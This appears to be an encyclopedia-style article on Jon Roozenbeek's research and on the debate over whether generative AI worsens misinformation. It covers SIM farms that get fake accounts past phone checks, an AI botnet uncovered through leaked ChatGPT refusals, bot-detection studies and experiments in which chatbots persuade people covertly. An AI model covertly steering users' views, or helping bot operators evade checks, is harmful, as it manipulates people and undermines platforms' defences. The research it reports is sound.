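# Jon Roozenbeek on generative AI and the risk of misinformation

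## Who Jon Roozenbeek is and what the dispute about AI misinformation is about

Jon Roozenbeek is a psychologist at the University of Cambridge who studies why people believe false or misleading claims and how to make people harder to fool. He is best known for his work on prebunking, which means warning people about misleading content and showing them a weakened, refuted example of it before they encounter the real thing. In his work, misinformation means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive.

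Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have argued over whether generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) will make misinformation a bigger problem. Some expect a large increase in convincing falsehoods that are cheap to produce. Others think the fear is overblown, including Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) in *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary in a Harvard journal. Roozenbeek has spoken about the issue only rarely and briefly, and he wrote most of his longer texts on it with co-authors.

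### From Donbas to *Bad News*

Roozenbeek came to study misinformation through his interest in the war in Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine where fighting broke out in 2014. He told Falling Walls, a science foundation that had just given him a prize, that he began his PhD in 2016 because he was in awe of the people he had met on Kyiv's Maidan square during and after the Euromaidan revolution (*Jon Roozenbeek's Innovative Battle Against Propaganda and Misinformation*, 2024). He wanted to understand the war and the part that propaganda played in it. According to his University of Cambridge staff profile, *Dr Jon Roozenbeek*, his thesis (2020, in Slavonic Studies) was about propaganda and ideology-building in the Russian-occupied part of Donbas.

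Roozenbeek found that years of heavy propaganda in Donbas had failed to build the pro-Russian identities it was meant to build, and in the Falling Walls interview he called Russia's campaign in Ukraine "very amateurish". After years studying a large propaganda effort that missed its main objectives, he has some reason to doubt that more propaganda simply means more persuasion. That lesson may or may not carry over to AI, and he does not apply it to AI in the interview.

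Roozenbeek's work on countering misinformation began in 2017 with pilot studies of what he calls "fake news" games. The first to reach a wide public was *Bad News*, a free browser game that Cambridge researchers and DROG, a Dutch media platform, released in February 2018. Players run a fake-news business and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They earn badges for using common misinformation techniques: playing on emotion, polarising an audience, promoting a conspiracy theory, discrediting critics and trolling. Roozenbeek later helped develop *Harmony Square*, in which the player sabotages elections in a small town, and *Go Viral!*, about falsehoods around COVID-19. He told Falling Walls that he and his colleagues at first thought fake news on social media was a fairly straightforward problem, and only gradually realised how complex it was.

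He did part of this work as a British Academy postdoctoral fellow at the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab, and then became a lecturer in psychology and security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. He now directs the Influence and Technology Lab, which spans Cambridge's psychology department and the communication science department of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where he is an associate professor. A Vidi grant from the Dutch research council NWO funds the lab.

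### Inoculation, from toothbrushing to fake experts

The idea behind the games goes back to the years after the Korean War. Some American prisoners had chosen to stay with their captors, and many Americans blamed brainwashing. Research on persuasion at the time dealt almost entirely with how to make messages more persuasive. The social psychologist William McGuire asked how to help people resist them, and in 1961 he proposed that exposure to a weakened form of an argument could prepare the mind for the full-strength version, much as a vaccine made from a weakened virus prepares the body.

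McGuire first tried the idea on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth. Someone who has brushed every day since childhood has probably never heard a case against it, so she has no defence ready if she meets a persuasive one. Inoculating her takes two steps. The first is a warning of threat, in which she is told that people will try to convince her that brushing does harm. This gives her a motive to prepare. The second is a refutation in advance, in which she hears a weak version of the argument, such as that brushing scrapes away the enamel, along with the reply that gentle brushing with a soft brush does little damage. If she later sees a slick video that makes the case at full strength, she has an answer and some practice in using it. The weak version has to be strong enough to make her want to defend her belief, but not strong enough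 to persuade her.

McGuire and others then found that the protection could extend to arguments the inoculation had never mentioned. During the 1988 US presidential campaign, Michael Pfau and colleagues compared messages that refuted the attack people were about to hear with messages that refuted something else, and found them about equally effective. Prebunking would have little practical use without some of this broader protection, because nobody can foresee every false claim.

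Technique-based inoculation builds on that finding by teaching people to spot a method of manipulation whatever the topic. The toothbrusher would learn to recognise a fake expert, a man in a white coat with no dental training, and could then apply the lesson to claims about vaccines or diets. *Bad News* works this way. Source-based inoculation instead warns people about an unreliable source, such as a particular website or, in some recent research, AI-written text in general. A large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI that generates text, can produce a new false claim in seconds, so refuting claims one by one looks hopeless. If those claims use the same manipulation techniques as before, training people to spot the techniques should still help, but only trials can show whether it does.

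### Three ways in which AI could raise the risk

Simon, Altay and Mercier sort the fears about generative AI into three kinds: that it will increase the quantity, quality, and personalization of misinformation. Quality here means how persuasive the content is.

Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his co-authors studied a Russian propaganda campaign that had adopted AI tools. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, they found that the campaign could publish more while readers found it no less credible. Publishing many posts used to make a campaign easier to detect. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Puppets or partners?* that a campaign that wanted thousands of posts had to work from templates, and a platform's software can easily flag identical posts. An LLM can reword one message thousands of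 times for almost nothing.

The largest body of evidence on persuasion comes from experiments with chatbots. Researchers from Oxford and the London School of Economics tested 19 language models on nearly 80,000 people. An opinion column in The Star, *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025), reports that when the researchers told models such as GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and information while arguing about healthcare funding or immigration, the models produced around 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. The column likens this to the Gish gallop, in which a debater piles up claims faster than an opponent can check them, and says the models became more persuasive but less truthful. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so chatbots may now be capable of more than the experiment showed. The effect may still be smaller in ordinary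 life, because the participants had agreed to a conversation that someone scrolling through a feed could abandon after one line.

Personalization can fit a message to the person who reads it or to the person who posts it. As an example of the first, Kunst and colleagues cite leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy, which describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that gathers millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates content at scale. They link the firm to campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. The Hong Kong campaign came two years before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence of what today's generative AI adds. LogiVote, a platform with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, is an example of the second. It writes a different comment for each supporter to publish from their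 own account. Friends then read something that sounds like the person they know and cannot see that a campaign office ordered it. These cases show that such tools exist and that political customers buy them, but not whether the tools change anyone's opinion.

On the usual account, AI-generated misinformation does harm only if people see it, believe it, and act on it, for instance by voting differently or refusing a vaccine. AI makes the problem worse only if the effect is greater than it would have been without AI. Each of the feared changes affects a different step in this process. Extra volume matters only if more people see the content. More persuasive writing matters only if readers are paying attention and are open to changing their minds. Personalization requires good data about the target, and the personalized message has to work better than a well-made general one.

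The 2026 midterm elections in the United States show how large the gap can be between producing AI content and misleading voters with it. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites a *New York Times* count of at least $137 million spent on AI-generated advertisements. He also quotes Harvard's Ash Center, which by late October had found no standout case of a deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered media showing a real person doing or saying something they never did) that seriously misled a group of voters. This is weak evidence that deepfakes did little harm, since one could mislead voters without being noticed, but it does count against the more dramatic forecasts.

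The chain may be too simple. In *The Psychology of Misinformation* (2024), Roozenbeek and van der Linden point out that people sometimes share claims they do not believe, and they treat believing and sharing as separate matters with partly different causes. Propaganda can also succeed without convincing anyone. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write that Russian influence operations, meaning coordinated and concealed efforts to shift public opinion, now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to influence what they talk about. They introduce a study in which researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. If the goal is attention, a large volume of propaganda could do damage even when it fails to persuade, and evidence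 that people rarely change their minds would be less reassuring than it seems.

### What Roozenbeek has said about AI, and where

He made his most direct statement in December 2025, when he and colleagues launched a price index for fake accounts. He told reporters that generative AI makes bots (social media accounts run by software, often posing as people) more persuasive and harder to spot (Euronews, 2025). The statement was a two-sentence comment on a study of market prices.

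Roozenbeek also speaks for himself in the Falling Walls interview of the previous year, where he is even vaguer about AI. Asked for the three main goals of his research, he mentioned reducing people's susceptibility to misinformation and fostering better relations between groups, then ended the third goal with the wish to "mitigate any adverse impacts of modern technologies such as Generative AI". The word "any" leaves open whether there are such impacts and how large they might be. The sentence is evidence that he had the subject on his agenda in 2024, but not that he thought AI had made misinformation worse.

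The book that he and Sander van der Linden, also a Cambridge psychologist, published that March adds little about AI. It is a natural place to look for his views because, according to the prologue, Roozenbeek wrote the first drafts of the chapters. The table of contents has no chapter or section on AI, and the index has no entry for artificial intelligence, generative AI or language models. The index lists one page for ChatGPT, in the chapter on why people believe misinformation, and one for deepfakes. The deepfakes page is also listed under "techno-panic" and "Sisyphean cycles", the psychologist Amy Orben's term for the way each new technology sets off the same round of alarm. This suggests that deepfakes came up in a discussion of past panics, but an index is weak evidence of what the two of them concluded.

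Roozenbeek's recorded talks focus on subjects other than generative AI. At the International Journalism Festival in Perugia in 2024, he explained to journalists how they might predict which falsehoods were about to spread and debunk them beforehand. Mackie reports in *Tackling lies online* that the warning about AI on that panel came from Charlotte Maher of the investigative group Bellingcat, who was worried about faked audio. In a webinar for EU DisinfoLab, an organisation that tracks disinformation in Europe, Roozenbeek discussed who buys and sells online manipulation and why its price follows that of SIM cards. No podcast or Dutch-language interview in which he discusses generative AI has been found, although one may exist.

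The co-authored papers discuss AI at much greater length, but it is hard to tell which ideas in them are Roozenbeek's. *Puppets or partners?*, a preprint of February 2026, has fifteen authors, listed alphabetically after Kunst, so Roozenbeek's position doesn't show how much he contributed. In the same month, Uppsala University publicised *The seven roles of generative AI* (Nygren, Spearing and colleagues, 2026), a review that weighs AI's uses against misinformation as well as its dangers. Roozenbeek is the sixth of its seven authors, and every quotation in the university's press release, *Generative AI in the fight against disinformation* (2026), comes from Thomas Nygren. Roozenbeek also put his name to an American Psychological Association consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, October 2025).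 Its declared subject is health, so it should not be counted as a statement on AI.

His lab has made "the social science of generative AI" one of its research themes. The University of Cambridge page on its projects lists published work on whether language models share human biases for and against social groups, on keeping AI agents out of surveys and political polls, and on using language models to bridge political divides. None of this work tests whether misinformation from an AI is more persuasive than misinformation from a human.

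## His claim that AI makes bots more persuasive and harder to spot

Roozenbeek made his clearest statement on generative AI in a University of Cambridge press release, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published on 11 December 2025. He said that generative AI lets bots adapt their messages to seem more human, and even tailor them to other accounts, and added that "bot armies are getting more persuasive and harder to spot."

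These two sentences contain separate claims about detection, personalization and persuasion. Each needs its own evidence, because being persuasive and being hard to spot don't always go together. Roozenbeek's claim about personalization covers only what bots can now do. He described bots as already becoming more persuasive and harder to spot, so testing those claims requires comparing today's bots with older ones.

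### What a fake account costs

He was commenting on a study of the market that supplies bots with accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of getting a fake account past a platform's phone check. Roozenbeek was the senior author and led it with Anton Dek of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

Most platforms ask new users for a phone number and text it a one-time code to confirm that a person with a real phone is signing up. SIM farms get round this check by running thousands of physical and virtual SIM cards and selling the use of a number for as long as it takes to receive one code. The buyer signs up with the number and gets the code from the vendor, who can then sell the same number to someone who wants an account on another platform. Dek says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms.

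Virtual phone numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identify a bulk provider, and many platforms now block them. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one big vendor and more than 90% with numbers from another. They attributed much of the difference to whether the vendors used virtual or physical SIMs.

The researchers identified 17 vendors and narrowed them to the ten with the most traffic. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index draws on four of these at a time and gives daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The study used a year of prices, up to July 2025. The table shows the average price of one verification in four countries and what 1,000 would cost.

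| Country | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

A working account costs more than this because some attempts fail. If the buyer had to pay for every failure, 1,000 American accounts would cost about $290 at a 90% success rate and about $1,240 at 21%. Prices also vary by platform. The Jerusalem Post reported that an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. In the same article, Roozenbeek called the costs "absolutely trivial".

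The team also looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link with elections on Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing.

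Rising demand from influence operations could plausibly explain the election figures, but prices can also rise because supply shrinks, for example if a platform blocks more numbers before a vote. The sums are also small. At WhatsApp's global average price of $1.02 per account, a 15% rise adds about $150 to the cost of 1,000 accounts.

The index measures the price of accounts. It doesn't directly measure who or what writes the posts, or whether readers believe them. The study year began about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, so the data allow no comparison with the time before. Manipulation was already cheap before ChatGPT. A 2022 study that Dek co-wrote found that about ten euros could buy 200 fake comments on a typical post, or five cents a comment. At that price, AI has little room to make comments cheaper, and making them better would be a bigger change.

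### The botnet in the press release

The press release does give one example that involves AI, a botnet of 1,140 accounts on X that a study had uncovered "last year". The release doesn't name the study, but *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) describes a botnet of the same size. The example is older than "last year" suggests. Yang and Menczer first released their study in July 2023, and they found the accounts by searching tweets from October 2022 to April 2023, when ChatGPT was at most a few months old.

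Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. A careless operator's software would post the refusal as a normal tweet. The search found 9,112 accounts, but when they checked 100 by hand, about three-quarters seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and they used those links to find the 1,140 accounts. The bots used stolen selfies, followed and replied to one another, and mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

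The botnet is good evidence that existing tools could miss AI bots. Botometer, a widely used detector that considers over 1,000 features of an account, rated almost all of the botnet's accounts as human. OpenAI's own text detector did better on a test set of half bots and half humans. But when Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short posts such as "thank you" and "amen" contributed to the errors.

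The botnet provides almost no evidence of persuasion. Yang and Menczer did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and the average bot had 74 followers, about 14 of which were other bots in the network. The botnet is also an unusual case, because they caught it only through the refusals its operator had not filtered out. Their search would have missed a more careful operator, so the study can't show how common or how good such bots were.

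### Whether people and software can spot AI bots

*When Detection Fails* (2025) reports the test that most resembles bots' ordinary output. Participants judged whether individual tweets came from a human or an AI. They were right 61.2% of the time when the tweets came from a standard model, and 53.9% when they came from a model with extra training to write like social media users. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. An operator who trains a model this way can therefore produce single posts that readers can barely tell from human ones.

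More context gives people only limited help in spotting bots. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) read whole Reddit-style discussions and still failed to identify the human discussion in 39% of cases. Accuracy rose with discussion length up to about eight comments, then fell. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) tested people on 305 accounts, including bots that learned to adapt their behaviour. The participants' pooled reports classified 64.5% of the accounts correctly, more than any automated detector the researchers tried, but there were 38 bots that no participant reported.

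Detection software has improved since the 2023 botnet. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, including Menczer, had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users and trained detectors on the results. They scored each detector by how often it would rank a random AI post as more AI-like than a random human one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On single posts from the old botnet, earlier tools scored between 0.54 and 0.62, and the best new detector scored 0.72. The new detectors scored about 0.97 on the team's own test data, so they are much less accurate on bots unlike those they were trained on. Averaging the scores of all of an account's posts gives a firmer basis for judging the account.

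On this evidence, "harder to spot" is right for ordinary readers and for software that sees only text, but it may be less true for the platforms. The accounts in the 2023 botnet followed each other and shared the same links, and Yang and Menczer note that this coordination could reveal them even if their writing seemed human. Platforms can also see IP addresses and other technical signals. Outside researchers can't easily check how well platforms detect bots, because the data has become harder to get.

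### Whether AI is more persuasive

There is strong evidence that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was human or AI.

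The researchers measured shifts in opinion against those of people who had chatted about something non-political. Random laypeople moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters, some of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than the laypeople, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, it raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

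This supports Roozenbeek's statement that bots are "getting" more persuasive, at least for the underlying models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. Earlier research had also suggested that LLMs did no better than ordinary campaign methods, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models now outperform standard campaign advertisements.

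However, AI's advantage seems to depend on how much it can write. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A short post has even less room for facts, so AI would probably lose much of its advantage on social media.

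A bot still has some advantage. The slowed-down AI matched the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, about twice as much as random laypeople had in an earlier experiment. An influence operation is more likely to employ ordinary workers than debating champions, so even an AI that writes short messages might do better than the people it replaces. The comparison with laypeople is rough because the results come from two different experiments.

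Reading a post is also different from having a conversation. In the earlier experiments with 19 language models, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. The difference was 2.94 points, so the fixed message must have moved opinion by about 7 points. That is a lot for a single message, but participants were taking a survey and had reason to read it.

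The effect was much smaller in the experiment closest to everyday conditions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

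Bots may be more persuasive than that chatbot because they can raise a topic themselves, and hundreds of them can make an opinion look popular. But they may also be less persuasive, since people choose to use a chatbot and read its answers, whereas they can scroll past a stranger's post. The 1-point result is therefore a better guide than the 21-point one to what a bot can do covertly, though it doesn't measure this directly.

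Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Bots could repeat their message many times, but these experiments do not show whether repetition would sustain the effect.

Most of this research is about policy opinions rather than whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. However, arguing for the conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, and a later correction reversed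 the change in belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies, though an operator could choose a model with weaker safeguards.

So the models have become more persuasive, but it is much less certain that bot armies have. A direct test would put AI-written and human-written posts from many accounts into people's feeds and compare what readers believed afterwards. None of these experiments did that. Felix Simon (2026), a co-author of *Misinformation reloaded?*, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that AI persuasion in general may be hard to turn into real influence.

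### Whether tailored messages work better

The evidence that personalizing messages makes them more persuasive is mixed. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages changed people's attitudes, but that tailored messages had little advantage over a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

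Live debates produced a more favourable result. According to the research review in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in about two-thirds of trials when it had demographic details about the person it was talking to. The review also describes another study in which matching messages to the reader brought only limited gains on average.

When Roozenbeek spoke of bots relating to other accounts, he may have meant a simpler kind of tailoring, in which bots just reply sensibly to what someone has written. This would help them pass for human even if it persuaded nobody. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that AI messages imitating real users came closer to those users' habits when the model was given their replies from similar discussions. On present evidence, tailoring seems to help bots pass for human more than it helps them persuade people.

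### Making fake accounts more expensive

Roozenbeek and his co-authors propose making fake accounts more expensive, a remedy that does not depend on telling AI text from human text. Every fake account needs a phone number, which he calls a "choke point". In Euronews, the team recommends that governments regulate SIM cards and require identity checks, which would raise the price of each account. Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards there are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The researchers also suggest that platforms show an account's country of origin, as X recently began doing. Unlike prebunking, these measures don't require readers to do anything.

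Higher prices would probably deter spammers more than governments. At average prices, a botnet of 1,140 accounts would cost $114 to verify with British numbers and about $5,600 with Japanese ones. The higher cost could make a low-margin scam unprofitable, but a state could easily afford it. Dek adds that state actors often use their own closed infrastructure, although he suspects they outsource some work to smaller players in the market.

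If one country's numbers become expensive, someone who wants Facebook accounts can also use another country's. Russia banned third-party account registration, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian numbers, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from elsewhere. Country labels would make such accounts easier to notice, but many of the vendors in the study also sell ways around the labels. Tighter rules would be most useful on Telegram and WhatsApp, where a campaign needs local numbers.

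In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, which could test part of the idea. The researchers say their index can track the effects once the law is in force. If British prices rose while those in similar countries stayed flat, that would be better evidence than the current comparison with Japan and Australia, which differ from Britain in many other ways. Identity checks also make life harder for people with honest reasons to keep their number private. SMSPVA, one of the vendors in the study, told The Jerusalem Post that it served such people and rejected the description of its business as a grey market.

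Roozenbeek now has funding to continue this work. The European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) includes his Cambridge project "The Digital Manipulation Economy" (DiME). The project's title suggests he will keep studying the market for manipulation rather than whether AI-written posts change minds. The team behind the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index also plans to extend it beyond the price of SMS verifications.

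## Where he stands towards those who call the fears overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Roozenbeek has made no known reply to that argument, but over the next two years he co-wrote several papers disputing the view that misinformation is a minor problem, including one that rejects an earlier article by Altay and Mercier.

### The sceptical case

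In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a larger supply of misinformation raises consumption only if people want more than they can find, or if something is holding production back. They see no sign of either. False stories are cheap to make, usually free to read and so numerous that many already go unnoticed, and AI doesn't give people more time to read. The people who consume the most misinformation tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they seek it out. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand matters more than supply.

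The argument works better for material that people seek out than for a bot's reply under a neighbour's post, which reaches readers who weren't looking for it.

Better-quality misinformation may not add much to the risk either. People have been able to fake convincing pictures with Photoshop for decades, yet fact-checkers still struggle more with crude crops and real photographs taken out of context. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would rarely see the improved falsehoods. AI can also help honest journalists. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that misinformation would have to gain 20 to 100 times as much appeal as reliable news to shift the balance between the two.

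That estimate follows from how rare misinformation is. Suppose one in every 100 articles a person reads is misleading. If AI makes the reliable articles 1% more appealing, she reads about one more of them. Misleading articles would have to become 100% more appealing for her to read one more of those. But this compares only totals, and an extra reliable article about the economy does nothing to correct an extra false one about vaccines.

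Simon, Altay and Mercier distinguish writing a tailored message from getting it to the right person. Generative AI helps with the writing, but the cost of reaching people remains. Earlier studies of political advertising matched to personality found at best small effects that varied with the context. The models of 2023 also had no direct information about their users. The three add that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI could do more harm elsewhere.

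### What the sceptics have revised

Simon, McBride and Altay (2024) applied the argument to that year's elections in *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*, published two months before the American vote. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at those elections, in which nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote, and concluded that AI had mattered much less than older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie.

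Much of their case rests on research into how little election campaigns persuade voters. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found that the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Their nine new experiments gave the same average. In another study, an eight-month social media advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. Other researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars struggle to persuade voters, better writing alone is unlikely to make a bot operator succeed.

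These results may not carry over to every subject. Voters in a general election usually know the parties and have long-standing loyalties. A false claim about a new vaccine or an unfamiliar local candidate meets less resistance.

Simon and Altay have also conceded several points since 2023. In an excerpt from the 2025 review, *Generative AI and elections*, they accept that cheap, high-quality content probably helps producers of misinformation more than it helps newsrooms, which have reputations to lose. They note that chatbots have begun to remember their users, and that models such as GPT-4 can guess a person's location and occupation from Reddit posts. They also accept that AI content could have more influence on topics where little other content is available. In 2023 they mentioned chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them only in a footnote, calling the idea "entirely speculative",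 but the 2025 review has a section on relationships between humans and AI.

They kept their conclusion because they think readers care more about who is speaking than about how polished the content is. They write that a low-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a high-quality one from an ordinary user.

Their evidence on AI persuasion has become outdated faster. In 2025 they could still cite a review that described the persuasive effects of language models as small. AI has since out-argued elite debaters in conversation, and in 2026 Simon himself published an article whose title calls it "a worryingly-good persuader". Their doubts about tailored messages have held up better. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research in which highly customized messages worked no better than a single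 basic argument. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also supports the general forecast. It predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale.

### What Roozenbeek has signed against the sceptics

Roozenbeek is the third of seven authors on the fullest reply to those who doubt that misinformation in general matters. *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay et al., 2024) disputes the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on notable political outcomes or behaviour. It argues that, on a "reasonably inclusive" definition, misinformation is common enough to matter, and that studies have shown effects on important beliefs and behaviours. Neither the abstract nor the keywords mention AI.

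How rare misinformation is depends on the definition, and Roozenbeek agrees with the sceptics that it is rare if it means only fabricated news. The Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), a feature for the journal *Science*, cites an estimate that fabricated news makes up 0.15% of what Americans take in from the media each day. If you define misinformation that way, Roozenbeek said, "you don't really see it very much".

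The health statement he signed uses his usual, much wider definition, which also covers misleading claims. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Every fact in it was true, but it suggested that the vaccine had killed him, though there was no evidence of that.

According to the Pulitzer Center, more than 54 million Americans saw the story on Facebook. Jennifer Allen of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues tested how such headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, then used existing data on how often people act on that intention. They estimated that 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the most popular stories of this kind. The estimate depends on several steps, but it shows how a small effect on each reader can add up. Brendan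 Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks it isn't useful to call the *Tribune* story misinformation. Scientific American describes the dispute over misinformation as largely about definitions.

The health statement is fairly cautious about causation. Van der Linden and colleagues report very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller ones on attitudes and small ones on intentions. They note that few studies measure behaviour directly. One of those few found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunisation in Italy.

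In 2024 Roozenbeek also co-wrote a paper about deliberate lies with several of the same colleagues. They name Altay and Mercier among the academics who have questioned whether anyone can reliably identify misinformation. One of their answers is to compare what people say in public with what they say when lying carries a penalty. Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer, called the 2020 election a fraud in front of reporters, then told a federal judge ten days later, "This is not a fraud case." As evidence of harm, Roozenbeek and his co-authors note that the share of Republicans who thought the result legitimate fell from nearly 75% on election day to around 40% within days, as Trump stepped up his false claims. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because on election day those voters did not yet know they had lost.

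The liars in this paper are politicians, tobacco and oil companies, and a television network. Language technology appears mainly as a way to detect lies. None of the harms in these papers required generative AI. A wider definition makes misinformation a bigger problem, but much of what it adds comes from newspapers and politicians, who already have large audiences and can write misleading headlines without AI. Someone who holds this view could consistently think that AI adds little, or that it adds a great deal because the wider definition would cover millions of AI posts that are misleading without being false.

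### The seven roles of generative AI

In their review, Roozenbeek, Thomas Nygren and others identified recurring uses of generative AI in recent studies and grouped them into seven roles. They listed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of each, a method from business planning called SWOT analysis. The table, drawn from Uppsala University's summary, gives one benefit and one threat for each role.

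| Role | Benefit | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | Explains and translates complex information | Gives wrong answers without clear sources |
| Guardian | Flags suspect content and coordinated campaigns | Mistakes irony or fair dispute for misinformation |
| Persuader | Corrects misconceptions through dialogue | Produces manipulative messages quickly and cheaply |
| Integrator | Summarises arguments and supports discussion | Creates a false balance between claims |
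| Collaborator | Suggests counterarguments and questions | Makes users overconfident in its answers |
| Teacher | Gives rapid, personal feedback | Spreads errors as study material |
| Playmaker | Helps design games that train resistance | Rewards the wrong behaviour if the design is poor |

The Persuader role comes closest to the fears that Simon, Altay and Mercier reject, because a model that can talk someone out of a false belief can also talk them into one. The threats listed for this role include microtargeting and mass production, so Roozenbeek has co-authored a warning about both. But Nygren, Spearing and colleagues (2025) called the preprint an essay in *The Seven Roles of Artificial Intelligence*, and a SWOT analysis lists what could go wrong without measuring how often it does, so someone could accept every row of the table and still think the fears overblown. The recommendations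 are also moderate. Nygren and colleagues want responsible implementation, and in the preprint they recommend regulation, transparency, human oversight and teaching people how AI works.

Roozenbeek's best-known experiment on language models is about prejudice. In a study published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, he and his colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had no further training to follow instructions or suit users' preferences, produced sentences that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders, as did some of the models with further training. More careful selection of training data reduced the bias substantially. Those models are now several generations old. The experiment is also only indirectly about misinformation, since a chatbot that habitually disparages outsiders might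 deepen divisions without stating anything false.

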